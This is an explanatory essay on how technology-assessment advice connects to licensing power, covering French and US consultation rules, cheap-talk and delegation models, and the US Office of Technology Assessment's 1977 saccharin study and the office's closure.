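# Advisory and approval powers in technology assessment: how far advice shapes licensing decisions

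## Advice, approval and the ways of connecting them

Technology assessment is the organised study of what a technology can do, whom it may benefit and what harm it may cause, usually on behalf of people who must make decisions about it. Governments have set up bodies to assess drugs, reactors, pesticides, food additives and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Some of these bodies also decide whether a product may go on sale, but many can only report their findings.

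An expert committee may find a serious risk in a new pesticide but have no power to stop it. The person who does have that power may be busy, may disagree, or may never have asked for the report. The finding will matter only if it reaches that person in time and is awkward to ignore. Legislatures have arranged for this in quite different ways.

### Who assesses and who decides

An assessment body is an organisation that examines a technology's risks, benefits or performance and reports its findings. Similarly, a house surveyor can tell a buyer about rot in the roof but cannot call off the sale. Approval power is the legal authority to permit, set conditions on, refuse or withdraw a technology's development, sale or use. A town's building department has this kind of power over house extensions, since owners may not build without its permit.

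European food law assigns advice and approval to different organisations. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks and advises. According to its *Risk Assessment Vs Risk Management*, it analyses existing studies and has no laboratories and does no new research. The European Commission, the member states' authorities and the European Parliament make the decisions, which include approving pesticides and food additives, according to EFSA's *EU institutions and agencies*.

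Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, control over the outcome. A thesis jury has formal authority because it can reject the thesis. But they observe that outside members who get involved only once the thesis is finished usually have to accept it, because they have no time left to do anything else. Real authority then lies with whoever shaped the thesis earlier. Similarly, an overloaded manager may sign whatever her division heads send up, and she need not be lazy or weak to do so. A poorly informed person who overrules a well-informed one may easily pick something worse, so following the advice is sensible as long as the two want roughly similar things. Aghion and Tirole build a formal model on this point. An assessment body with no approval power can therefore sometimes control a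 decision.

An adviser's influence is the difference between the decision made and the one the decision-maker would have made without the advice. This is harder to observe than how often the adviser and the decision-maker agree.

### Why governments keep the two apart

Some governments let the assessor make the decision as well. The European Union separated the two roles in its General Food Law of 2002, which created EFSA as the assessor and left decisions with political institutions. The stated purpose was to make the distinction between science and politics clear. The Commission later called this separation the "single biggest innovation" in the law, in a text that EU Monitor reproduces. Food Safety News' *Risk Assessment vs. Risk Management* (2014), a repost of an article by EFSA, credits the separation with transforming the safety of Europe's food, though EFSA is not a neutral judge of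 that. barfblog's *EU vs North America uses of risk analysis* (2014) quotes EFSA's explanation and suggests that the arrangement may be why Europe is "somewhat messed up over food".

One argument for separating advice from approval is that it makes assessors more independent. Officials who estimate a risk and must also answer for jobs lost to a ban have a motive to find the risk small. Even if they resist that motive, outsiders cannot tell where the estimate ended and the policy judgement began. An assessor who does not have to defend the decision has less reason to skew the findings.

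Another argument, made by an EU court, rests on accountability. In 1998 the Council of the EU withdrew its authorisation of virginiamycin, an antibiotic used to make farm animals grow faster, because it feared that resistance would pass from animals to people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that the practice posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it. Pfizer, the world's only producer, sued, arguing among other things that the Council had departed from the committee's conclusions, and lost in 2002. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, quotes the judges' reasoning that the committee's members had no democratic legitimacy or political responsibilities, and that "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". On this view, scientists can say how likely a harm is, but institutions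 that answer to a parliament should decide how much of it a society will tolerate.

Advice and approval are also separated because of legal competence, meaning who has the right to act. A licensing decision binds companies and has to survive a challenge in court, and the statute normally names the office that may take it. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, note that the US Congress often gives one agency exclusive authority over a problem but forbids it to proceed without consulting another agency whose mission the decision affects. They point out that merging agencies, though tidier, is politically difficult because congressional committees stand to lose their oversight and the agencies and their constituencies resist. Some of the separation therefore reflects what legislatures can achieve politically more than any principle.

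One risk is that the approver simply defers to the advisers. Paskalev (2012), writing at the European University Institute, argues that political authorities turn to "science-based" regulation to show that their decisions are not arbitrary, but in practice end up following obscure scientific bodies with even less legitimacy than their own. If so, nobody accountable has really made the decision. The opposite risk is that other considerations outweigh the scientific finding. The review *Role of risk analysis in EU food governance* reports that economic and political factors enter at the decision stage, often reflect an imbalance of power in favour of major industry and political stakeholders, and often overshadow nutrition and health. Both criticisms can be right, since an approver could defer to the experts on files that nobody is lobbying about and override them on the rest.

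Delay is a more ordinary problem. Freeman and Rossi describe companies that had to apply to one agency after another to build power lines across US federal land. In 2005 Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate the process, and nine agencies signed an agreement in 2006, but the agreement had little effect. Those agencies held permitting powers of their own, so this case is more severe than one with a single adviser and a single approver, but each body that must be consulted or give approval adds some delay.

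### Six links

Several arrangements lie between a report that nobody has to read and an assessor who signs the licence. French lawyers have names for three of them. Les Carrés Rouge's textbook *L'essentiel des institutions administratives* distinguishes the *avis facultatif*, an opinion that the authority is free to seek; the *avis simple*, which it must seek but may disregard; and the *avis conforme*, which it must seek and follow. Freeman and Rossi arrange American consultation rules on a similar scale, from least to most burdensome for the agency that acts. They write about agencies consulting other agencies, whereas the adviser on a technology is more typically an expert committee, but the rules have the same structure. With the two ends of the scale included, there are six links between advice and approval, listed here from weakest to strongest.

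| Link | What the decision-maker must do | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Free-standing advice | Nothing | The US Office of Technology Assessment wrote about 750 studies for Congress, and no licence depended on any of them. |
| Optional consultation | Nothing, though the law expressly allows it to ask | The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "may consult" any other federal agency about an application to register a pesticide. |
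| Required consultation | Obtain the adviser's report before deciding | A US federal agency must consult the government's fisheries service before it issues a permit that might affect a protected marine species. |
| Duty to answer | Accept the advice or give reasons for rejecting it | Before issuing pesticide regulations, the EPA must ask the Secretary of Agriculture for an opinion and, if one arrives in writing within thirty days, publish it with a response. |
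| Required recommendation | Withhold approval unless the adviser is in favour | The US energy regulator cannot authorise a liquefied natural gas facility that would affect military training unless the Secretary of Defense concurs. |
| Approval by the assessor itself | There is no separate decision-maker | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence on a new drug and itself decides whether the company may sell it. |

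Optional consultation differs little from free-standing advice. Agencies are normally free to talk to each other, so Freeman and Rossi doubt that a "may consult" clause produces much consultation that would not have happened anyway. Its main use is to prevent anyone from later arguing that Congress disapproved of the contact.

Required consultation at least ensures that the decision-maker has the report. NOAA Fisheries, the fisheries service in the table, says its consultation requirement covers anything a federal agency proposes to do, from funding a project to issuing someone else a permit. But a decision-maker can consult and then proceed as planned. Les Carrés Rouge's *L'essentiel du droit public* notes that even a failure to consult does not automatically make a decision unlawful in France, where judges ask, among other things, whether the failure could have influenced the outcome.

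A duty to answer requires the decision-maker to put its reasons in writing, so a court can examine them and strike down the decision if they are arbitrary. The duty is more demanding when the reasons must meet a higher standard. The Pfizer judgment set a high one by requiring an EU institution that disregards a scientific opinion to explain why, at a scientific level "at least commensurate with that of the opinion in question". An approver with no scientists of its own will struggle to do that, which is one reason to expect it to follow the advice. US hydropower licensing is stricter still. Freeman and Rossi explain that the energy regulator may reject another federal agency's recommendation only if it believes that following it would conflict with its legal duties, and it must publish findings to support that belief. This makes the adviser's view the default, and licensing starts to resemble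 a negotiation between agencies.

When approval requires a favourable recommendation, the adviser holds a veto. The approver may still refuse after receiving a favourable recommendation, so the adviser has slightly less power than under the French *avis conforme*, which the authority must follow. Freeman and Rossi warn that vetoes create collective action problems, because each holder can block what the others want.

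When the assessor also makes the approval decision, getting findings to the decision-maker is largely no longer a problem. Carpenter (2024) uses the term "approval regulation" for systems that require a minimum of experiments on a product and base the government's licence partly or wholly on the results. Concerns about independence and accountability remain, but they now arise within one organisation, where outsiders find them harder to see.

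This ranking reflects formal rules, which do not always match actual authority. In the fisheries example, the Endangered Species Act formally imposes required consultation, but the resulting advice can strongly constrain an agency. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), Justice Scalia wrote for a unanimous Court that a wildlife agency's opinion is advisory in theory but has "a powerful coercive effect" in practice. An agency that departs from the opinion must give reasons, which ordinarily means investigating species and habitats it knows little about. The opinion can also set conditions under which the agency may lawfully harm some of the protected animals. Officials who ignore those conditions lose this legal protection. At the time of the judgment, someone who knowingly broke the rules risked a civil fine of as much as $25,000 each time, and a criminal conviction could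 mean a year in prison and a fine of as much as $50,000. The government told the Court that agencies very rarely proceed with an action that the wildlife service has found likely to jeopardise a species. Some of those agencies might have changed their plans anyway, but given the penalties, the advice probably had some influence.

### What advice can change

Most of the rules above concern a single decision, such as whether to approve a particular pesticide or gas terminal. The effect of advice on a single decision is the easiest to check, because the two can be compared directly. But a decision that departs from the advice may still have drawn on it. The Council rejected the committee's conclusion on virginiamycin but, according to the court, relied mainly on matters that the committee had analysed.

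Advice can also change the standards that an approver applies to later decisions. For example, an opinion that alters one of the EPA's pesticide regulations affects every application under that regulation, including ones the adviser never sees. The US Nuclear Waste Policy Act makes one agency's standards binding on another. The EPA sets limits on radioactive releases from waste repositories, and the nuclear regulator may not license a repository on terms inconsistent with them. Where an adviser can only propose a standard, the adviser's influence is harder to trace, because after a few years the standard looks like the approver's own practice.

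Finally, advice can change the law that creates the approval power. If legislators learn from a report that no one has the authority to block a dangerous product, they can give an agency that power. They can also narrow a power that the report shows to be useless. This may be the main way a body that advises a legislature has influence, and its record on individual licences would reveal almost nothing about that influence. The evidence for this kind of influence is bound to be weaker, though, because accidents, elections and lobbying also lead to new laws, and a report that came before a statute may have had little to do with it.

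Carpenter considers the suggestion that governments should license frontier AI models much as the FDA licenses drugs. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Carpenter doubts that simply copying the FDA's approach would work, because regulators would have trouble defining the product and the harms are too deeply uncertain for ordinary probabilities. Models can be tested before their developers release them, which is called pre-deployment evaluation, and Carpenter suggests that better methods of evaluation could help with some of these difficulties. If so, assessment bodies could do useful work on frontier models well before anyone settled who should have the power to refuse to license them.

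## What models of advice and delegation predict

An approver who relies on an adviser has to ask whether they both want the same thing. An adviser who leans slightly towards approval has a reason to make the evidence sound slightly better than it is, and an approver who knows this will discount the advice. Economists have worked out how much information still gets through, and when the approver would do better to let the adviser decide.

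### Why advice becomes coarse

The standard model is the Crawford-Sobel model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose a regulator must decide how widely farmers may use a new pesticide, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (without limits). Every point on the scale is equally likely to be best for the regulator, and only the adviser knows which one is. The adviser prefers a choice that is higher than the regulator's best point by a fixed amount b, the bias, and the regulator knows b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the choice and its own ideal. No message carries a direct penalty for the adviser, and the regulator cannot check what the adviser says, so economists call this cheap talk.

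If the regulator believed exact figures, an adviser whose evidence pointed to 0.40 would report 0.40 plus b. The regulator would learn to subtract b, the adviser would add more, and exact figures would soon convey no information. Rough categories can still be informative. An adviser who can only say "low" or "high" can exaggerate only by a whole category, and if that would overshoot the adviser's own ideal, the adviser tells the truth.

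When the adviser names a category, the regulator picks its midpoint. At the border between two categories, the adviser must be indifferent between naming either one, so the adviser's ideal at that point, b above the border, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Each category must therefore be 4b wider than the one below it. (Dean (2017) works through the algebra for the mirror image, with the bias on the receiver's side, in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*.) If the lowest of N categories has width w, the widths add up to Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N distinct messages are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is below 1.

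Within a category of width w, the regulator's squared error averages w²/12. Averaged over all the categories, the expected loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3.

The term 1/(12N²) is the loss from having N equal categories, and the rest of the loss comes from the categories being unequal. With no advice, the regulator picks 0.5 and expects to lose 1/12, or 0.083. If the adviser makes the decision, it is always b too high, and the regulator loses b².

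| Bias b | Distinct messages | Loss with advice | Loss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 1, which conveys nothing | 0.083 | 0.09 |

At a bias of 0.05, the categories run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. An adviser who leans towards wide use is therefore fairly precise when warning against the pesticide and vague when endorsing it. At a bias of 0.2, one message covers everything from 0 to 0.1 and a second covers the rest, so the regulator gets the second message nine times out of ten.

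The adviser is also worse off because the regulator cannot believe exact figures. At a bias of 0.05, the adviser loses about 0.018, but would lose only 0.0025 if the regulator could believe them. The adviser would gladly promise to be honest but has no way to make the promise credible.

These figures hold only if the two sides settle on the most informative pattern of talk. There is always another equilibrium, which Dean calls "babbling", where the adviser talks at random and the regulator ignores it. Under further assumptions, Sobel and Crawford prove that the pattern with the most categories is best for both sides before the adviser has seen the evidence, and that the regulator does better under this pattern as the two sides' preferences get closer. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that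 such categories exist, but the theorem itself is correct.

Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) show in *Noisy talk* that an adviser and a decision-maker can both be better off when the channel between them sometimes garbles the message. They also describe related work in which a mediator or several rounds of conversation have a similar effect. The procedure for giving advice can therefore matter even when nobody's preferences change.

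An adviser can be biased even when it wants to help the people it advises. In Hanson's *Warning Labels as Cheap-Talk*, a drug regulator knows more than consumers and could warn them about a drug instead of banning it. But any small market failure tempts the regulator to misstate the drug's quality for the consumers' own good, and consumers who suspect this do not fully believe the warning. This is one explanation of why governments ban drugs instead of just advising against them.

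### When the adviser should decide

In the table, the regulator does better to delegate the decision at biases of 0.05 and 0.2, and to keep it at 0.3. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that this pattern is quite general: delegation beats communication unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. In the pesticide example, this follows from the formula, because the loss from advice with two or more messages is always above b², the loss from delegation. Keeping the decision becomes better only above a bias of about 0.29, and advice is already worthless from 0.25.

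The ratio of the loss from advice to the loss from delegation is largest when the adviser is nearly unbiased. When the bias b is small, the loss from advice is roughly b/3 and the loss from delegation is b². At a bias of 0.01, the regulator loses over thirty times as much from advice as it would from delegation. This may surprise a legislature that thinks it safe to keep a trustworthy adviser in a purely advisory role.

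But Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) point out in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* that the result can fail if the decision-maker is unsure how far the adviser's preferences differ from hers, if she has information of her own, or if the adviser has only part of the relevant information. All three conditions are common in technology assessment.

Licensing is often a choice between yes and no, which also affects how much advice differs from delegation. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, study a principal who must accept or reject a project on the advice of an agent who leans towards acceptance. If the principal has no information of her own and the agent's bias is small, advice and delegation lead to the same decisions. The agent can recommend only acceptance or rejection, so there are no intermediate recommendations to distort,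 and the principal follows the advice.

A regulator can benefit from following an adviser even when the adviser is strongly biased towards approval. Suppose a product has a 40 per cent chance of being good, and that approving a good product gains as much as approving a bad one loses. Without advice, the regulator refuses. Under the simple signal structure that Garfagnini and colleagues use, she still follows an adviser who values a good product up to six times as highly as she does. She knows that she will approve some products she would have refused had she seen the evidence, but refusing everything would be worse. If the bias is larger still, she ignores the advice. A regulator who would have approved without advice, however, always listens to such an adviser, because a recommendation to refuse is credible from someone who favours approval.

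When the principal has information of her own, advice does better than delegation. It also does better than a vote in which both must accept. In such a vote, the adviser's yes counts only if the principal also votes yes, so the adviser can be less careful. Where a recommendation is required, both must also agree, but the approver normally hears the adviser's view before deciding.

Theorists disagree about the opposite arrangement, in which the informed party proposes and the principal keeps a veto. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Marino (2007) disputes this in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*. According to Garfagnini and colleagues, the reason is that a veto can deter the agent from proposing certain poor projects, even when the agent's bias is small. Mylovanov (2004), in *Veto-Based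 Delegation*, shows that a principal with a veto can achieve any outcome compatible with the agent's incentives if she can choose in advance what happens after a veto. The value of a veto therefore depends a good deal on the default that follows it.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested some of this on 466 people in a laboratory in Amsterdam. A "worker" knew which of three projects was best, and a "manager" could either hear the worker's advice or let the worker choose, perhaps from a shortened list. Their interests agreed in three possible situations and conflicted in a fourth. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when they conflicted. Advice carried more information than the simpler equilibrium models predict, and managers often kept the decision. When managers had to delegate, 66 per cent left all three projects open if the chance of conflict was 25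 per cent, and 13 per cent did if it was 60 per cent. The results are some evidence that theory alone understates how useful advice can be. They do not directly test the pesticide example, where the adviser's preference differs from the decision-maker's in every situation.

### Approving what one cannot check

Aghion and Tirole instead assume that neither the principal nor the agent initially knows what each project is worth, and that finding out takes effort. The principal, who has formal authority, becomes informed with probability E, and the agent with probability e. An informed principal picks her favourite project. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite, which on average gives her a fraction α of the value of her own favourite. She approves it because choosing blindly could be disastrous. Her expected gain, before the cost of her effort, is EB + (1−E)eαB, where B is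 the value of her favourite. The agent has real authority when only he is informed, which happens with probability (1−E)e.

The model also shows why the agreement rate is a poor guide to influence. In a special case, α is the chance that the licensing office and its adviser prefer the same project. If the office learns the facts for itself 20 per cent of the time and shares the adviser's preference 70 per cent of the time, it overrules 6 per cent of recommendations, so the agreement rate is 94 per cent. The recommendation settles the 80 per cent of cases in which the office does not know the facts. A second office that learns the facts 90 per cent of the time and shares its adviser's preference 95 per cent of the time has almost the same agreement rate, 95.5 per cent, but the recommendation makes a difference in only 10 per cent of its cases.

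The agent's effort also depends on who has authority. When the principal checks more often for herself, the agent gains less from investigating and so investigates less. If she hands him the decision, he works harder, but she loses control. Aghion and Tirole also find that an agent whose interests differ enough from the principal's withholds information that would help her investigate, because she might then overrule him. They also consider an intermediate arrangement in which the agent goes ahead without permission and the principal can stop him later at some loss to herself, so she steps in only when the damage is large. Product safety regulation is somewhat similar where companies may sell first and regulators may withdraw a product afterwards.

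In licensing, the informed party is often the company applying for the licence, since it ran the tests and wrote the application. A licensing office that cannot check the application is like the uninformed principal in these models, and it will tend to approve what the company proposes. An assessment body can help by making the office better informed.

### Evidence the regulator can check

In the models so far, the adviser could say anything. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts these with a tradition, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which the informed party can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. Ruling out lies changes the result greatly.

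When sellers can prove the quality of their products, the seller of the best one has every reason to do so. Buyers then know that a silent seller does not have the best product, so the seller of the next best wants to show proof too, and so on down the line. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), buyers therefore assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

The same reasoning applies to the pesticide regulator when the adviser's bias is 0.3, a level at which cheap talk conveyed nothing. If the adviser can hand over the study, the regulator can respond to silence by assuming the true value is 0. The adviser would rather the regulator act on the true value, which is 0.3 below the adviser's ideal, than on 0, which is further below it. So the adviser discloses the study, and the regulator's loss falls from 0.083 to zero.

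Full disclosure depends on the regulator knowing that the study exists. If there is an even chance that nobody did one, the adviser may be silent because there is nothing to report, and the regulator can no longer assume the worst. At the same bias, an adviser who does have a study now hides any result below about 0.41, and the regulator responds to silence by choosing 0.41. Her expected loss is about 0.057, which is lower than with no advice but well above the loss under full disclosure. A rule that makes companies register their tests before running them helps because the regulator can then see when a result is missing. An assessment body with a right to see the raw data can have the same effect, even if it has no power over the licence.

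### What the models leave out

In all of these models, the adviser speaks to a single listener. A published warning also reaches journalists, courts and legislators, and an approver who ignores it may have to explain why if the product later hurts someone. Published advice can therefore influence an approver who does not believe it. Publicity can also change the advice, since an adviser who fears a public panic may describe a risk more mildly in public than in a private memo.

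In the Crawford-Sobel model, the bias is fixed and known, but companies can change it, for example by funding an adviser's research or offering committee members jobs. Capturing the approver harms communication as much as capturing the adviser, because the bias is only the distance between their preferences. An honest adviser will have trouble conveying anything to a captured regulator, who will discount the advice as slanted against the industry.

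Dessein's remedy requires an approver who can legally delegate the decision, and many cannot. In cheap-talk models, advice also affects a decision only by changing what the approver believes, so these models do not cover an approver who follows advice because a court would otherwise strike the decision down.

These models also assume that no one can dismiss the adviser. An approver with that power could get more informative advice, because an adviser who wants to stay may become less biased relative to her preferences, but the adviser may instead tell her what she already thinks. Agreement would then rise while she learned less, and she would have difficulty noticing because the advice would keep seeming right to her. An adviser whose budget she controls has much the same incentive to agree with her.

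## The US Office of Technology Assessment: advice to a legislature

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied technologies for Congress from 1974 to 1995. Congress could ignore its reports and could close it by withholding a year's funding. OTA could influence licensing decisions mainly through changes in the law.

### How Congress designed the office

Congress wanted technical advice from outside the president's departments. In the *Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, it said that neither its own mechanisms nor the agencies that reported to it could supply adequate, independent information about the effects of technology. The new Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was to give early indications of a technology's probable benefits and harms, which Congress would treat as "one factor" in its decisions. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) argues that this desire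 for independence from the executive did more to bring about OTA than the environmental concerns that had inspired the idea of technology assessment.

OTA's governing board had six senators and six representatives, with each chamber's seats split equally between the two parties. The director was a non-voting member, whom the board chose for a six-year term and could remove sooner. The board could issue a recommendation only if a majority of its members agreed, so on a full board every recommendation needed support from at least one member of each party.

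OTA's reports generally described several policies that Congress might adopt and left the choice open. This caution came partly from experience. According to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), Congress disliked where an early director, Russell Peterson, was taking the office, and he lasted less than a year. His successor, John Gibbons, worked to keep OTA out of controversy.

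Any committee chair could request a study, including on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. The law also let the director start one after consulting the board. But OTA did every project at a committee's request, according to *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*, published in The Scientist just after OTA closed. Kunkle concludes that Congress's tight control made OTA an information agency rather than an independent early-warning body. OTA was therefore unlikely to report on a risk that interested no committee, even a serious one.

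OTA had good access to evidence. Federal departments had to give it information and technical help on request, and its board could subpoena witnesses and documents. Its founding act forbade it to run laboratories, but it could pay others to do tests. It also recruited a panel of outside experts for each major study. In March 1995 it had 190 employees, a yearly budget of $21.97 million and an output of around 50 publications a year, according to *On the Edge* (1995), by the American Institute of Physics.

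### Saccharin in 1977

The clearest case of OTA's work bearing on an approval decision was saccharin, then the only calorie-free sweetener on sale in the United States. Under the Delaney clause, which Congress added to food law in 1958, the FDA could not consider a food additive safe if it caused cancer in people or animals. The clause did not let the agency weigh an additive's benefits against that risk.

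OTA's report *Cancer Testing Technology and Saccharin* (1977) traces how the FDA came to propose a ban on saccharin in food. In 1972, after early results suggested that saccharin caused bladder tumours in rats, the FDA limited its use in food. It then waited for a review by the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government. In December 1974 the Academy reported that impurities or flaws in the experiments might explain the tumours, so the FDA kept its interim limits and waited for a Canadian study. The Canadian researchers fed some rats saccharin and others the main suspected impurity, and bladder tumours increased only in the rats that ate saccharin. On 9 March 1977 the FDA announced that the law required it to take saccharin out of food, and in April it published a proposed ban. The Academy's advice had probably delayed this step by more than two years, although the Academy,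 like OTA, had no power over the FDA.

By 1977, the FDA had to ban saccharin even if advisers told it that diabetics and dieters needed the sweetener. Only Congress could change that requirement. On 29 March that year, Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, and its senior Republican, Richard Schweiker, asked OTA for a study. Kennedy also chaired OTA's board, which approved the request the next day.

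The senators asked OTA how well existing tests predicted cancer in humans, how large the risk from saccharin was, what benefits it had and whether any substitutes were coming. OTA's staff worked with an eleven-member panel, mostly from medical schools and research institutes but including a vice president of the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. OTA also commissioned twelve short-term tests, which look for genetic damage and take weeks rather than the years an animal study takes. OTA had a draft ready for a hearing on 7 June, about ten weeks after the board's approval.

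OTA largely supported the science behind the ban. It found that animal tests reliably predict whether a substance will cause cancer in humans, though they could not show how many people would fall ill. In three independent experiments, rats that ate large amounts of saccharin over long periods developed more bladder cancer. OTA concluded that saccharin was a potential cause of cancer in humans, but that nobody could reliably estimate the risk. Studies of human populations were not sensitive enough to settle the matter.

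Two findings were more helpful to saccharin's defenders. Pure saccharin caused mutations in only three of the ten completed short-term tests. Impurities caused mutations in the only test system tried, so the impurities might still account for the tumours in rats. OTA also found that no one had tested whether calorie-free sweeteners measurably improve health. Defenders could therefore claim benefits that opponents could not disprove, though opponents could point out that the defenders had no evidence.

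Both sides used these findings when the Senate debated the matter on 15 September. The *Congressional Record* (1977) shows that Senator Gaylord Nelson cited OTA's report and quoted the chairman of its panel, who was "rather hesitant" to see pregnant women use large amounts of saccharin. Nelson wanted shops to sell it separately, so that nobody would eat it in processed food without choosing to. Schweiker replied that impurities might be the real cause of the harm, and that 18 months might be long enough to find a way to remove them. This was close to what OTA's commissioned tests had suggested. Kennedy accepted that some people would get bladder cancer and that no studies demonstrated benefits. He argued that Congress should order such studies and delay the ban in the meantime, because banning saccharin might also harm people with diabetes, obesity or heart disease.

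Nelson told the Senate that everybody's mail was running 100 to 1 against the ban and that he did not expect to persuade anyone. The bill passed by 87 votes to 7, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 382*. The House passed its own version in October, and The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that officials attributed the vote largely to pressure from constituents.

The resulting *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* became law on 23 November 1977. It barred the government for 18 months from restricting saccharin solely on the basis of toxicity studies it already had. Food containing saccharin had to carry a warning that it might be hazardous to health and that saccharin had caused cancer in laboratory animals. The act also required the government to ask the National Academy of Sciences to investigate saccharin's impurities, the benefits of sweeteners and the case for weighing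 risks against benefits in food law.

### Whether the law followed from the report

OTA's findings did not imply that Congress should suspend the ban. A senator who accepted all of them could have voted with Nelson, on the ground that a carcinogen with no proven benefit has no place in soft drinks, or with Kennedy, because the size of the risk was unknown and people plainly wanted the product. OTA had recommended neither course, so its agreement rate with Congress cannot be calculated for this case.

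The timing also suggests that the report had little to do with the suspension. A House subcommittee held hearings on the ban on 21 and 22 March, a week before the senators made their formal request to OTA. *Sack Saccharin*, a 1977 article in Science for the People, a magazine that favoured keeping the ban, reported that more than 100 members of Congress already supported reversing it by early summer. Given the mail members were receiving, Congress would very likely have blocked the FDA even without a report from OTA.

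In November 1978 the Academy delivered one of the studies that Congress had ordered, and it too classed saccharin as a potential carcinogen, though one of low potency, as NZPA-Reuter's *Saccharin 'cancer risk'* reported. Although two assessment bodies had now told Congress much the same thing about the hazard, it still did not let the ban proceed. It extended the moratorium to June 1981 in *Public Law 96-273* (1980), then for two more years, and then for another two in the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act Amendment of 1983*.

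The case that OTA had more influence on the details is plausible but not strong. The warning label matched its finding about rats, and the Academy's assignments covered gaps that OTA had identified. Many constituents were writing to say that the rat tests were worthless, and an OTA report supporting that view would have made it easier for Congress to declare saccharin safe. Instead, Congress required a warning and left the Delaney clause in place. But Congress could have based the same label on the FDA's own evidence, and the senators had asked about benefits before OTA started writing.

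Later evidence was more favorable to saccharin than OTA's assessment. The FDA withdrew its proposed ban in 1991 because of new studies, and Congress dropped a separate requirement for notices in shops in *Public Law 104-124* (1996). The label itself lasted until December 2000, by which time the government's National Toxicology Program had taken saccharin off its list of carcinogens, according to Food Engineering's *Congress Clears Saccharin*. Congress had departed from the natural reading of the best available advice, and its decision held up fairly well. That was partly luck, since nobody voting in 1977 could have known what the later studies would find.

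### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994 after promising to cut federal spending. Blair notes in *Closing OTA* (2013) that their plans singled out OTA, by far the smallest of the agencies that served Congress. In March 1995 Connie Mack, the Republican senator in charge of Congress's own budget, said he intended to end OTA's funding, and the agency closed that autumn.

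Critics of the OTA said it was slow, duplicated the work of other agencies and favoured Democrats. Each charge had some basis, but none is fully convincing.

Many OTA studies took a year or more, a long time for a committee with a bill to write. OTA could work faster when a committee needed it to, as it did on saccharin, but one urgent study is little evidence of its usual pace. Even then, the final saccharin report came out in October, after the Senate had voted, so senators had to rely on the draft and the panel's testimony.

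Kunkle found that members of Congress had raised the charge of duplication when they first considered creating OTA. To guard against this, the founding act put the heads of two other congressional support agencies on OTA's advisory council and required OTA to coordinate with the National Science Foundation. Other bodies did study the same subjects. In the saccharin case, the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed the animal evidence less than three years earlier, but its review came before the Canadian study and had not covered everything the senators wanted to know.

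As for bias, Cato Unbound reports that a joint project of the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution found in 1991 that members of both parties considered OTA "highly credible". Republican Senator Chuck Grassley praised its analyses, and Republican Representative Amo Houghton tried to save it by trimming its budget and moving it into the Library of Congress, as The Washington Spectator's *The Quiet Defunding of the OTA* recounts. OTA had still made enemies. The engineer Granger Morgan, who had worked there, told the Center for Study of Responsive Law (2026) that it got into trouble partly through its prominent work on subjects such as "Star Wars", the Reagan administration's plan for defence against nuclear missiles. Even a balanced report on such a programme could anger its supporters by describing technical problems.

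The political scientist Bruce Bimber offers a different explanation in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, his study of OTA. He argues that an institution's structure shapes the political strategy of the experts who work in it. OTA had to serve committees with opposing aims under a board split evenly between the parties, so it had good reason to avoid taking sides, which kept it credible. But in *The Death of an Agency* (1998), Bimber shows that Congress picked OTA for closure because its budget was tiny, few voters had heard of it and it had no constituency. Because OTA was neutral, no party, industry or campaign group had a strong reason to fight for it.

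Bimber also observed, in a passage quoted by Cato Unbound, that OTA's contribution to policymaking was less "formalized or institutionalized" than that of Congress's other support agencies. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a committee sends to the full chamber, and members need those estimates to proceed even when they dislike them. Congress did not depend on OTA in this way, and its work could continue if OTA was late or closed altogether.

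Morgan's account and Bimber's are compatible, because an agency can annoy a few powerful people while being of no urgent concern to everyone else. Morgan himself wrote in 1995 that OTA "got lost in the dust of the political stampede" to shrink government. OTA might not have lasted longer by taking sides. Peterson's short tenure suggests that Congress would not have tolerated a more assertive office, and an ally of one party would have been an obvious target when the other took power. A fixed role in the legislative process would probably have protected OTA better than a change of tone, but this is a guess based on one closure, which followed an unusual election in 1994.

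### Evidence of its effect

OTA affected what Congress heard. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2022) studied the witnesses whom congressional committees invite to testify. According to Mclaren's summary in *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?*, committees that had relied on OTA before it closed in 1995 have since drawn fewer experts from research organisations. Because the committees continued their work without OTA, this decline suggests that OTA had been bringing in expertise, or helping committees to find it, in a way that nobody else fully replaced. But a change in who testifies does not necessarily change a law, and is even less likely to change what a regulator approves.

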